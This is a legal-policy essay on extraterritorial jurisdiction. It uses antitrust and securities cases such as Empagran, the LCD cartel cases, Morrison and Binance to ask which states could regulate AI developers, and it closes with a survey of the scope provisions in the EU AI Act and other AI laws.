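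The US government also opposed the foreign buyers. It offers leniency to cartel members that confess, and it feared that fewer would do so if customers worldwide could then sue them for triple damages.

The buyers also argued that the cartel could not have kept prices high in Ecuador without keeping them high in America. Vitamins are easy to ship, so if American prices had stayed low, traders could have bought vitamins in America and resold them in Ecuador until the cartel collapsed. In 2005 the appeals court found this plausible but ruled that "gives rise to" requires proximate cause, so it wasn't enough that the foreign harm would not have happened without the American effect.

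Breyer had asked why American law should displace the choices of Canada, Britain or Japan about protecting their own customers. In a critique described by the blog series *Throwback Thursday*, the legal scholar Ralf Michaels objects that the named plaintiffs came from Ukraine, Ecuador and Panama. The objection is fair, because Canada, Britain and Japan can pursue a global cartel themselves, whereas many poorer states have no effective way of doing so. *Empagran* defers to the authority of those poorer states, so their residents have to rely on it. People in a state with a weak AI regulator likewise cannot count on another state's effects rule to protect them.

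### One cartel, two outcomes

From 2001 to 2006, six Asian makers of liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels fixed prices at secret meetings in Taiwan. Motorola and its foreign subsidiaries had bought panels for mobile phones, and Motorola sued for $3.5 billion. The Justice Department separately prosecuted AU Optronics, a Taiwanese manufacturer, over panels for notebook computers and monitors. The same distinction separates the two cases.

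| Route of the panels | Share of Motorola's panels | Motorola's claim for damages | Counterpart in the criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a buyer in the United States | about 1% | could proceed, as import trade | $638 million of panels; enough for conviction |
| To a foreign factory, then to the United States inside a finished product | 42% | failed | $23.5 billion of panels; conviction upheld on this ground too |
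| To a foreign factory, then into a product for another country | 57% | failed | not part of the American effect |

The shares come from Justia's *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corp* (2014). The claim over the 57% was never strong, because those panels did not enter the United States in any form. The dispute was mainly over the 42%.

In March 2014 the Seventh Circuit ruled that the effect of these panels on American commerce was too remote. American enforcement agencies argued in a brief, described by the Federal Trade Commission, that the ruling contradicted the court's own precedent, and the court withdrew the ruling in July. *Extraterritoriality and Input Cartels* (2014), an article by a professor at New York University, argues that the effect was plainly direct. It likens the panel makers' agreement to "a bullet straight through to the phone buyer's purse", because they knew that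 they were making parts for Motorola phones.

In his second opinion, in November 2014, Judge Richard Posner largely accepted this point but still ruled against Motorola. He assumed that the effect was direct, substantial and foreseeable. But Motorola's foreign subsidiaries had bought the panels abroad, and their injury did not come from any higher price that Americans later paid for phones. Motorola had said that it bought over $5 billion of panels itself, which Posner called "a critical misstatement", according to Courthouse News. He reasoned that Motorola had to seek remedies for the subsidiaries under foreign law because it had chosen to set them up under that law.

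The parent company could not sue over the cost of the finished phones either. Under *Illinois Brick*, a 1977 Supreme Court rule, only the first buyer of a price-fixed product can normally recover damages under federal antitrust law. American phone customers were even further down the chain. So for 42% of the panels, the cartel may well have raised American prices directly, but no private party could recover federal damages. By then the Justice Department no longer supported Motorola's claim. Covington (2014), a law firm on the winning side, quotes Posner's remark that Motorola had "lost its best friend". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2015 (SCOTUSblog, *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics*).

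The prosecutors did much better, winning convictions against AU Optronics, its American subsidiary and two executives after an eight-week jury trial (*United States v. Hui Hsiung*, Judge McKeown, 2014). The trial court fined the company $500 million and sentenced each executive to three years in prison and a $200,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and sentences.

The court upheld the convictions even under its own strict reading of "direct". The conspirators' meetings had raised their margins by an average of $53 on panels that sold for an average of $205. A panel made up 70–80% of the cost of a monitor, so if those averages held for monitor panels, the cartel's extra margin was close to a fifth of the cost of making a monitor. A Dell factory in Malaysia sent its entire output to the United States. The government's expert admitted there was no good data on how every panel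 reached its final buyer, but the court was satisfied that everyone involved understood where a large share of them would end up.

The case gives the effects test only partial support, because the conspirators had also sold panels directly into the United States, and the court said those sales alone were enough to convict. The Ninth Circuit's original opinion in *United States v. Hsiung* (2014) had relied on imports and left the effects ground undecided. The defendants also argued that *Morrison*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision on securities law, had ended this kind of reach over foreign conduct, but they raised the argument too late for the court to consider it.

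Prosecutors succeeded where Motorola failed mainly because the government doesn't have to show that it suffered a loss. Posner wrote that his ruling would not stop the Justice Department from bringing a criminal case or seeking an injunction. Foreign governments also seem to tolerate prosecutions better than private claims. Verrilli and colleagues told the Supreme Court that no foreign government had told American officials it disapproved of the panel prosecutions, though several had complained about foreign buyers seeking triple damages. They were defending the convictions, so they had reason to stress this.

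This complicates the case for using private lawsuits to get around borders, because a claimant under an effects rule may have to show that its own loss came from the effect in the regulating state.

AU Optronics also had a presence in the United States. Its American subsidiary had staff near the headquarters of its biggest customers, and the conspiracy ended when the FBI raided the subsidiary's Houston office. Without that presence, the United States would have had the same jurisdiction to prescribe but far less chance of collecting the $500 million fine.

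### Europe's version

European courts were slower to follow effects. In 1984 the European Commission found that wood pulp producers from outside the European Community, mostly Canadian, American, Finnish and Swedish, had coordinated the prices they charged customers inside it. The producers replied that they had done nothing on Community territory. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1988, the European Court of Justice distinguished between making a cartel agreement and implementing it. The Court based jurisdiction on the place of implementation, because companies could otherwise escape the law by making their agreements elsewhere. Producers that sold to Community buyers at the agreed prices were implementing the cartel there, even if they had no branch or agent in the Community.

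The Court presented this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction and avoided deciding whether effects alone would be enough. The rule is close to one based on placing products on the market, since it depends on sales into the territory. It would be hard to apply to foreign companies that harmed a market by agreeing not to sell there.

Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that American law exempted from antitrust rules. The Court saw no conflict in that, because American law allowed such associations to coordinate prices but didn't require them to. An exporter that is free of its own state's antitrust law can still be liable where its customers are. (The Commission's case later fared badly on the facts, and in 1993 the Court annulled most of its findings.)

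Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one, planned to combine their platinum businesses in South Africa. South Africa's competition authority did not object, but the European Commission blocked the deal in 1996 because it expected the new company and its one large rival to dominate world supply. There was no cartel to implement in Europe, but in 1999 the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It ruled in *Gencor* that the Commission may act when it is foreseeable that a merger will have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community.

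The court called the effect "immediate" even though the merger hadn't happened and a price rise might have been years off. It reasoned that the merger would immediately and permanently change the structure of the market, creating conditions in which abuse was possible and made economic sense. The Commission therefore did not have to wait for the abuse to occur.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed the effects test in *Intel* (2017). The Commission had fined the American chipmaker €1.06 billion, partly for payments and rebates that discouraged the Chinese computer maker Lenovo from selling notebooks with chips from Intel's rival AMD. Intel argued that it had supplied Lenovo in China and that few of the notebooks would have reached Europe. The Court ruled that jurisdiction can rest on either implementation or "qualified effects", meaning effects that are foreseeable, immediate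 and substantial. Probable effects are enough. The Court also refused to assess the Lenovo deals separately, because they were part of a wider strategy to keep AMD out of the market. The dispute over the fine continued for years.

### Acting before the harm

Merger control is the main part of antitrust law in which authorities routinely use predicted effects to stop something before it happens. Simple figures, chiefly the companies' local sales, determine whether they must notify the authority of a merger. The authority may then block the merger based on the effects it predicts.

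Under the EU's main test, companies must notify the European Commission of a merger, wherever their offices and factories are, if their combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have an EU turnover above €250 million. The exception is when each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Suppose an American company with a turnover of €6 billion, including €900 million across the EU, wants to buy a Korean company with a turnover of €400 million. If the Korean company earns €300 million across the EU, they must notify the Commission. If it earns €60 million there, they don't have to, though a national authority might still review the deal.

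Once merging companies have notified the Commission, they may not complete the merger until it clears the deal. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. The threat is credible because companies above the turnover thresholds have, by definition, a lot of EU business to lose. The thresholds also let companies check in advance whether the rule applies to them.

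A turnover test can also miss important deals. In 2021 the American gene-sequencing company Illumina bought Grail, an American developer of cancer tests that had no turnover in the EU. The Commission reviewed the deal at the request of several member states and prohibited it, fearing it would harm future competition in cancer testing. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal, despite its predicted effect, because the member states that made the request could not review it under their own laws. Germany had tried to close this kind of gap in 2017 with a test based on the price of the deal that applies to targets with substantial operations in the country.

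A similar rule for AI might require developers with large local sales to notify a regulator before releasing a frontier model. This would work quite well for companies that sell subscriptions but hardly at all for those that give their models away.

### The test applied to two AI harms

The 1982 Act covers only antitrust, but a state could copy its wording into an AI statute. Suppose state F from the running example has done so and wants to hold the developer in A responsible for the attack on its hospital. The attack has two versions. In the hosted version, a user in E gets the model to write the malicious code on the developer's servers in D and launches the attack the same week. In the open-weight version, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A year later, a stranger removes the model's safeguards, and an attacker runs the altered copy on a private computer.

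The attacker is the easy defendant, at least on paper, having aimed at F and hit it. The developer is harder.

If the developer sold subscriptions in F, a court could treat the service as import trade and skip the effects test. In the hosted version, the developer sells nothing there. The open-weight version is less clear, because people in F can download the model for free. The antitrust cases on imports all involve sales, so they don't settle whether a free download counts as import trade.

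In the hosted version, F has a reasonable argument that the effect was direct under the looser standard of the Second and Seventh Circuits, because only the user's decision stands between the developer's service and the attack, and the developer could have refused the request. Under the Ninth Circuit's stricter standard, the developer would reply that a customer's crime is an uncertain intervening event, much like the future innovations in the tomato seed case. This reply would be weaker if the model had carried out the attack itself from the developer's servers. In the open-weight version, more people stand between the developer and the attack. There were also intermediaries in the panel cartel case, but the computer makers and assemblers did what the cartel expected and the overcharge passed down the chain almost mechanically, whereas someone who strips out safeguards is doing what the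 developer tried to prevent. F would probably lose under the strict standard, and the result under the looser one is unpredictable.

Closing a hospital is serious, but closing one may not be a *substantial* effect on a whole country. F could try to add up every attack in its territory that used the same model, and the *Intel* judgment gives some support for judging a company's conduct as a whole. But if the attacker could have written the code without the model in another two days, the model's own effect may be that the attack came two days sooner, rather than the closure itself. Price-fixing cases involve a similar comparison, between the cartel price and the price under competition, which economists have practice in estimating. The estimate for AI misuse would be much rougher.

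The effects must also be *reasonably foreseeable*. A developer whose own tests show that a model can write working malicious code can foresee that somebody will misuse it somewhere. The panel makers could foresee effects in the United States in particular, because it bought about a third of the computers in question. A developer that hosts its model and has customers in E may have no reason to think of F. If the weights are open, anyone can download them anywhere, so harm is about equally foreseeable in every country with a hospital and an internet connection. The requirement would then exclude almost every state if a court asks whether harm in F specifically was foreseeable, and exclude none if it asks whether harm somewhere in the world was.

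The hospital has the simplest case under the "gives rise to" requirement, because its loss is the effect in F. If the same code also closed a hospital in a seventh state, *Empagran* would keep that hospital from suing under F's law. *Motorola* might even bar a suit by a company in F that owned the foreign hospital through a subsidiary. F's government would not need a loss of its own if it had the powers of American prosecutors.

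All of this assumes that the attack has happened. The 1982 Act applies to conduct that "has" an effect, so, like the Restatements, it is hard to apply to harm that hasn't happened yet. F has a better argument under *Gencor*, which is that publishing the weights changes conditions immediately and permanently, because nobody can recall them, so F needn't wait for the first attack. But the Commission could predict what two dominant platinum producers would do because it knew who they were and how they would profit, whereas F would have to predict the behaviour of strangers.

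## Why securities law turned from effects to the place of the transaction

In 1968, American courts borrowed an effects test from antitrust law and applied it to section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans deception in connection with the purchase or sale of shares and other securities. The Supreme Court rejected the test in 2010. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforces the ban, and since the 1960s courts have also let defrauded investors sue under it. Like the Sherman Act, section 10(b) does not specify how far it applies abroad, so for four decades judges decided that themselves.

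### The conduct and effects tests

Banff Oil was a Canadian company whose shares traded in New York as well as Toronto. In December 1964 its board offered 500,000 shares at $1.35 each to Aquitaine, the French-owned company that controlled it. A test well in Alberta struck oil in February 1965, and Aquitaine took delivery of the shares in March. An American shareholder sued, claiming that the buyers had known about the oil before the public did and that Banff had lost about $10 million on this sale and a later one.

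In *Schoenbaum v. Firstbrook* (1968), the Second Circuit held that American law could apply to share sales made in Canada. When a company sells new shares too cheaply, everyone else's shares lose value, including those that Americans hold and trade in New York. The court cited *Alcoa* in support.

Four years later, in *Leasco Data Processing Equipment Corporation v. Maxwell* (1972), the Second Circuit added conduct in the United States as another basis for applying the Act. An American company had bought shares of an English company in London. No American exchange listed those shares, but some of the alleged lies had been told in the United States. The court thought Congress would have wanted the Act to cover such a case if it had considered one.

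Judges came to call these the effects test and the conduct test. A fraud fell under American law if it had a substantial effect on American markets or investors, or if enough of it took place in the United States. The conduct test resembles the compute-location hook, since it depends on where the wrongdoer acted.

### Two rulings on the same day

Judge Henry Friendly wrote most of the early opinions on these tests. On 28 April 1975 he decided two cases about the collapse of Investors Overseas Services (IOS), a mutual fund business run from Geneva.

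IOS had sold about 11 million of its own shares at $10 each in 1969, nearly all of them to people outside the United States. By the following spring nobody wanted them. Howard Bersch, a New Yorker who had bought 600, sued on behalf of perhaps 100,000 buyers. A finance professor supported him with an affidavit saying that the collapse had damaged confidence in American underwriters and depressed American share prices. In the Second Circuit's *Bersch v. Drexel Firestone, Inc* (1975), Friendly accepted that the collapse had hurt the United States financially, but he ruled that such general effects were not enough. "Moderation is all," he wrote. He then set out different rules for different buyers:

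- Americans living in the United States could sue wherever the fraud took place.
- Americans living abroad could sue only if important acts in the United States had significantly contributed to their losses.
- Foreigners who bought abroad could sue only if acts in the United States had directly caused their losses.

If a New Yorker, an American in Paris and the American's French neighbour had all bought IOS shares at the same price and lost the same amount, the New Yorker could have sued. The American in Paris could also have sued, provisionally, because underwriters, lawyers and accountants had done some of the work in the United States. The neighbour could not have sued, because for foreigners the same work was "merely preparatory". Friendly admitted that no language in the statutes or their legislative history compelled these conclusions.

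The other case had foreign victims too. IIT, a Luxembourg fund from the IOS group, had invested $3 million in Vencap, a Bahamian company whose ordinary shareholders had put in $4,000. Vencap's American founder, Richard Pistell, then routed about $590,000 of Vencap's money to himself through a Swiss bank and another company, and used it to pay his taxes and debts. Friendly ruled that Congress had not meant to let the United States be used as a base for fraud, even against foreigners. IIT's investors might therefore have a claim, although the IOS shareholders did not.

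In *IIT v. Vencap, Ltd* (1975), whether New York had been the base for a fraud or only a place where it was prepared depended on details such as which lawyer drafted which document, and where. The trial court held six days of hearings and collected more than 3,680 pages of exhibits, but the Second Circuit still considered its findings inadequate to settle whether American law applied.

Other appeals courts adopted the two tests with their own variations. *Schoenbaum Revisited* (Langevoort, 1992) called the doctrine "both useless and problematic" for markets that had become international.

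### Australian shares and a Florida subsidiary

In 1998 National Australia Bank, then Australia's largest, bought HomeSide, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments for a fee. HomeSide counted the right to future fees as an asset, which was worth less if homeowners repaid their loans early, because the fees then stopped. Investors alleged that HomeSide's executives had made their models assume too few early repayments, and that the bank's managers knew this by July 2000 and did nothing. In 2001 the bank wrote down HomeSide's value by $450 million and then by another $1.75 billion, and the bank's share price slumped.

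Three Australians who had bought the bank's shares outside the United States sued in New York. (Robert Morrison, the American the case is named after, had already lost his claim because he hadn't alleged any damages.) The lower courts dismissed the suit under the conduct test because the main part of the alleged fraud had not taken place in Florida. All eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010) that the Australians should lose, and five of them also abolished the conduct test.

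Justice Antonin Scalia started from the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that an American statute covers only domestic matters unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The presumption guides how courts read statutes and doesn't limit what Congress may do. It applies even when there is no risk of conflict with foreign law. Scalia found no such indication in section 10(b). The Act's definition of commerce mentions foreign countries, but the Court had often held that such general wording is not enough. Another section expressly covers certain trades on foreign exchanges, and Congress would hardly have needed it if the whole Act already applied abroad.

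The Australians replied that they wanted to apply the Act only domestically, because the deception took place in Florida. Scalia thought the presumption would offer little protection if it gave way whenever a case involved some activity in the United States. He looked to the statute's "focus", meaning what Congress was trying to regulate or protect. Section 10(b) bans deception only in connection with a purchase or sale, so he concluded that its focus was the transaction. The section therefore applies only to securities listed on an American exchange and to other securities bought or sold in the United States, and the Australians' shares fell into neither category.

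Scalia was also concerned about conflict with other countries' laws. Australia, Britain and France had complained to the Court that American suits interfered with their own regulation. Countries disagree about what counts as fraud, what companies must disclose and whether investors may sue as a group. The majority wanted a test clear enough to avoid such conflicts.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, agreed with the result because the case had "Australia written all over it", but he defended the old tests. He argued that the presumption couldn't settle how much American involvement was enough, which was the real dispute, since nobody claimed that the Act covered wholly foreign frauds. Judges had refined the two tests over decades, and Congress and the SEC had left them in place. He imagined executives of a foreign company's New York subsidiary going door to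 door in Manhattan and tricking a retiree into putting her life savings into shares listed only abroad. He thought the majority's rule would bar her from suing, even though the deception and the loss both happened in the United States.

Stevens was right that the presumption mattered less to the outcome than Scalia's opinion suggests. The Court's choice of the Act's focus decided the case, and the Act could also be read, as Stevens read it, to focus on investors. His defense of the old tests was weaker, because he conceded that the appeals courts had applied them differently and was willing to consider a fixed rule excluding foreigners who sue a foreign company over shares bought abroad.

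*Morrison* did not change the effects test in antitrust law. Congress had written that test into the 1982 Act, whereas judges had created the securities version without a statute that set it out.

### Congress restores the tests for the government

Congress was finishing the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the Court ruled in *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*. A conference committee completed the bill within a day of the judgment (Stephan 2010). Section 929P(b) covers suits by the SEC and the Justice Department over foreign transactions. It requires either "significant steps" toward the fraud in the United States or conduct abroad with a "foreseeable substantial effect" there. Private investors got only a promise that the SEC would study their position. The SEC reported in 2012, and Congress left the rule for private suits unchanged.

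The drafting of section 929P(b) was unlucky, and read literally, the section may have changed nothing. It gives courts *jurisdiction* over these suits, but *Morrison* had just held that courts already had the power to hear them, and that the reach of section 10(b) is a question of what conduct the law prohibits, not of jurisdiction.

The Tenth Circuit faced the problem in *SEC v. Scoville* in 2019. Charles Scoville ran Traffic Monsoon, an internet advertising business, from Utah. It sold $50 packages that combined visits to the buyer's website with a share of revenue, and the SEC called it a Ponzi scheme, in which money from new buyers pays earlier ones. About 90% of the buyers lived outside the United States. The court concluded from the section's history and purpose that Congress clearly meant to bring back the conduct and effects tests for government suits, and it let the SEC's case proceed.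 The Supreme Court declined to hear Scoville's appeal and has not settled the question.

Antitrust law had drawn a similar distinction between public and private enforcement in the LCD panel cases, where prosecutors could act on effects that gave Motorola no claim. Stevens's reason for treating the two differently was that governments tend to show more restraint toward foreign interests than private plaintiffs do. A state writing an AI law would therefore find an effects rule easier to defend abroad if a regulator enforced it than if anyone could sue for damages, although a private damages award may be easier to collect in a foreign court.

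### How investors reacted

Many foreign companies list their shares both at home and in New York. After *Morrison*, an investor who wanted to keep the right to sue under section 10(b) could buy the shares in New York. In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, Robert Bartlett examined the trading of several hundred institutional investors and found little sign that they moved their trades to American exchanges to keep that right.

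Share prices also suggest that investors did not value the threat of American lawsuits. Licht, Poliquin, Siegel and Li found in *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (2018) that when the Court reduced that threat, the share values of foreign companies listed in the United States either rose or did not change significantly. If investors had valued the threat, those share values should have fallen.

These results suggest that investors cared little about private suits over foreign purchases. They are weaker evidence about the effects test as a whole, because Congress moved within weeks to restore it for SEC suits, so markets had little time to price in its absence.

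### Where a transaction happens

The new rule was simple for shares bought on a stock exchange. For everything else, courts had to decide where a purchase takes place.

In *Absolute Activist* (2012), a group of Cayman Islands hedge funds alleged that their manager had used their money to inflate the share prices of nearly worthless American companies. The funds had bought the shares privately, so the court could not rely on the location of an exchange. The Second Circuit ruled that a transaction is domestic if title passes in the United States or if the parties incur "irrevocable liability" there, meaning that they become bound to complete the deal. The nationality of the buyer, the seller or the company whose shares they trade does not decide the matter.

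This made the location depend on contract law and the mechanics of trading. The Second Circuit held in *City of Pontiac* in 2014 that an American who orders foreign shares on a Swiss exchange doesn't make the purchase domestic merely by sending the order from home. In *Choi* four years later, Korea Exchange futures trades were matched on an electronic platform in Aurora, Illinois, and settled the next morning by a Korean clearing system. The court held that the plaintiffs could plausibly argue that the trades became binding when they were matched in Illinois, so American commodities law could apply to contracts on a Korean exchange.

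Porsche's attempt to take over Volkswagen put more strain on the rule. In 2008 Porsche denied seeking control of Volkswagen, and hedge funds bet that Volkswagen's shares would fall. Then Porsche revealed that it had secured most of the shares. The price soared, and the funds lost heavily. Their bets were swaps, private contracts that tracked the price of Volkswagen's shares in Europe, and the funds said they had signed them in the United States. Porsche was not a party to any of the swaps.

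In *Parkcentral* (2014), the Second Circuit ruled that a domestic transaction is necessary but not always sufficient for American securities law to apply, although on a plain reading of *Morrison* the place of signing should have been decisive. It found the claims in this case so predominantly foreign that the law did not apply. If a domestic transaction were always sufficient, two parties in New York could subject any company in the world to American securities law by making a private bet on its shares. The court declined to offer a general test for what is too foreign, which brought back some of the uncertainty that *Morrison* was meant to remove.

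The Ninth Circuit refused to follow it in *Stoyas v. Toshiba* (2018). After an accounting scandal in Japan, an American pension fund sued over Toshiba receipts, certificates that represent foreign shares and trade in dollars. Toshiba denied any involvement in the receipts, which banks can create without a company's help. The court ruled that the Act applied if the fund had bought them in the United States, even if the fraud was foreign. Toshiba's involvement mattered only to the later question of whether its deception was "in connection with" those purchases. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, agreed with the Ninth in 2021.

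The clear rule settled most claims over shares bought on foreign exchanges. The remaining hard cases were those where private parties had some choice over where a transaction took place or who else it involved.

### An exchange with no address

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, began in China in 2017, moved its nominal headquarters to Japan and then Malta, and later denied having a headquarters anywhere. Malta's regulators denied responsibility for it. Customers in several American states sued over digital tokens they had bought on its website, arguing that Binance had sold unregistered securities.

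In the Second Circuit case *Williams v. Binance* (2024), both sides accepted that buyers and sellers became bound when Binance's system matched their orders. Binance argued that the matching happened on its exchange, which was not in the United States. The court replied that the matching could not have happened "nowhere". The customers alleged that the exchange ran on servers rented from Amazon, most or all of them in California, and the court found this enough to let the case go ahead.

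The court also reasoned that the customers had plausibly become bound in Texas, Florida and elsewhere before any server matched them with a seller. They had placed their orders and sent their money from home, and Binance's terms let it refuse a cancellation.

The ruling gives only narrow support to regulating by where the computers are. The court decided only that the customers' allegations were plausible, and nobody had yet proved where the servers stood. It used their location because Binance had given it no better basis for locating the trades. It warned that it might rule differently if a trade on a foreign-registered exchange merely happened to pass through American machines. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Rules U.S. Securities Laws Reach Certain Digital Asset Transactions* (2024) accordingly interprets the decision as applying only to unregistered exchanges that claim to have no country.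 Law360's *Binance Ruling Spotlights Muddled Post-Morrison Landscape* (2024) describes the law since *Morrison* as muddled. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Binance's appeal.

An AI developer that declares a home state and obeys that state's regulator is in a much stronger position than Binance was. A court following this ruling would have little reason to apply state D's law to the developer just because its servers in D answered a request from E. If the developer claimed to be based nowhere, it would invite several states to apply their laws at once, because the court added that a transaction like Binance's might fall under more than one state's law.

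### Conduct or confusion

Courts now apply the presumption to any American statute in two steps, which the Supreme Court set out in full in *RJR Nabisco* in 2016:

1. Has Congress clearly indicated that the provision applies abroad? If so, it applies abroad to the extent that Congress provided.
2. If not, what is the provision's focus, and did the relevant conduct happen in the United States? If it did, the case is a domestic one, even if other parts of it happened abroad.

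In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the justices disagreed about the second step. Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction equipment. Its former distributors in Europe began selling copies under its brand, mostly to foreign buyers, and a jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million under American trademark law. All nine agreed that the award could not stand as it was, but split five to four over why.

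Justice Samuel Alito's majority held that the conduct the statute prohibits, using somebody else's trademark in commerce, must itself take place in the United States. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other four, thought the statute focused on consumer confusion and should therefore cover foreign sales that were likely to confuse people in the United States. This disagreement is very close to the choice between conduct and effects. Alito objected that consumers can be confused almost anywhere, so a test based on confusion would apply American trademark law to commerce all over the world. Sotomayor answered, in substance, that the majority had turned a question about what Congress cared about into one about where the defendant acted.

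The difference could matter a lot for AI. Suppose Congress banned the release of frontier models without adequate safeguards but didn't mention foreign releases. A developer releases a model without those safeguards from servers abroad, and somebody uses it to shut down a hospital in Ohio. Under Sotomayor's approach, a court could treat the harm in Ohio as the focus and apply the law. Under Alito's, it would have to decide whether the release happened in the United States, which would probably take years if anyone could download the model. Congress could avoid the problem by adding one sentence about foreign conduct, as it did, clumsily, in 2010. The presumption governs only how American courts read American statutes, so other countries would have to check their own rules.

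### What an AI rule could copy

The nearest AI counterpart to the place of a sale is the market in which a developer offers its model, which is one of the grounds on which the EU's AI Act applies. A paying customer's billing address usually identifies that market, but resale can obscure it. Suppose a company based in F buys access to the developer's model in E and resells it in F without the developer's knowledge. Those sales could bring the developer under F's law by the reasoning in *Stoyas*, but a developer that had done nothing in F might escape that law by the reasoning in *Parkcentral*.

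A larger difference is who gets hurt. Section 10(b) deals with losses from buying and selling, so a rule tied to the transaction at least covers victims who traded in the country that made the rule. The hospital in F never bought anything from the developer. A sales rule can protect it only indirectly, if F makes safeguards a condition of selling there and the developer keeps them for its customers everywhere. It can't protect the hospital from a developer that stays out of F. It also doesn't apply to a model that a developer has finished but so far uses only internally, because there has been no sale.

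*Morrison*'s rule worked best for listed shares because a stock exchange is in a known country, which traders can identify before they buy. A notification rule modelled on merger control would give similar certainty to developers that sell access to hosted models. Most disputes would then be about resold access and downloaded weights, much as the disputes after *Morrison* were about swaps, receipts and tokens.

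## What current AI laws attach to

Most of the main AI laws apply when a company offers a model or service in a particular market. South Korea's also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, and California's applies to developers of very large models without specifying any required link to the state. Several of the laws have compute thresholds, but none depends chiefly on where the computers are.

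| Law | What brings a company under it | Hook | Does it cover a model the company hasn't released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | placing the model on the EU market | market-placement | disputed |
| EU AI Act, systems operated abroad | use of the system's output in the EU | close to effects | not while it is only in research or testing |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | conduct that affects the Korean market or users, even if it happens abroad | effects | possibly |
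| China's generative AI measures | offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | market-placement | no |
| California's SB 53 | training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | person-based, with no stated link to California | yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developing, deploying or operating such a model at least partly in New York | mixed | yes, if the link to New York exists |

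### Models and systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act separates general-purpose models from AI systems. A model such as GPT-4 is the trained network, and a system such as ChatGPT adds what people need to use it, including an interface. Article 2(1)(a) applies to any provider, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act also covers a provider that places a system on the market or is responsible for "putting it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments did not change these conditions.

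Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as selling access over the internet, building the model into a chatbot and uploading the weights to a public repository. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. On this reading, offering a model as a free download clearly counts as placing it on the market. The antitrust cases on import trade didn't settle whether free downloads count.

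The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations carries "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the model's provider. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it poses, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights under an open licence.

The guidelines also cover resale. Suppose state F in the running example had the EU's rules, and a company bought access to the model in E and built it into a product for customers in F. The developer would count as the model's provider in F, even though it had sold nothing there, unless it had clearly excluded distribution and use in F. With that exclusion, the company selling the product would take on the provider's duties. A developer can therefore avoid a provider's duties in F by excluding F in its contract, without waiting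 for a court to decide how foreign the sale was.

Modified models are harder for the EU to cover. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, someone who alters another company's model becomes a provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. The model in the running example took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the threshold would be 10²⁶ operations. Stripping the safeguards from published weights takes only a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it has none of a provider's duties.

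### When only the output reaches Europe

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reason. A European company could otherwise send data abroad, have somebody run a high-risk system on it there and import only the result. (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints the recitals beside the clause.)

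Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which applies when a system's output is used in the EU, is the closest the Act comes to a rule based on effects. According to Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, it covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. The text supports this reading, since Article 2(1)(a) names both, while Article 2(1)(c) and recital 22 name only systems. However, a model can come under the Act as part of a system. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when someone places a system containing the model on the EU market or puts that system into service there. The guidelines don't mention systems whose output alone reaches the EU.

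Suppose a firm in Toronto uses an AI system to rank applicants for a job in Lyon. The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk hiring systems can apply to the firm and the system's supplier. But this use doesn't by itself require the developer of the underlying model to assess whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

It is also unclear when output is "used in the Union". An obvious test would be whether somebody in the EU bears the risk, but Bartylla thinks this is wrong in most cases and proposes three steps instead:

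1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is.
2. Otherwise, if another EU law addresses essentially the same risk, that law's own territorial scope decides. For hiring or credit scoring, this might be data protection or banking law.
3. Only if neither applies does the location of the affected person count.

A system that regulates the temperature in a data centre abroad would fall outside the Act at the first step, even if the data centre provided critical services to Europeans. Bartylla would also excuse a provider that had done everything reasonable to keep its system's output out of the EU. Recital 22 refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, but the article omits that word.

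Bartylla argues that Article 2(1)(g), which lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", does not extend the AI Act to systems solely because their effects are felt in the EU. The European Parliament's draft expressly limited the provision to systems on the market or in service in the EU, and Bartylla sees no evidence that the negotiators meant to change that policy when they shortened the wording.

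### Research and internal use

Two exemptions in the EU AI Act protect research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". Recital 25 states that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

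A university model used only to help chemists with their experiments could be exempt from the EU AI Act under Article 2(6). Article 2(8) exempts a commercial chatbot in training until the company releases it.

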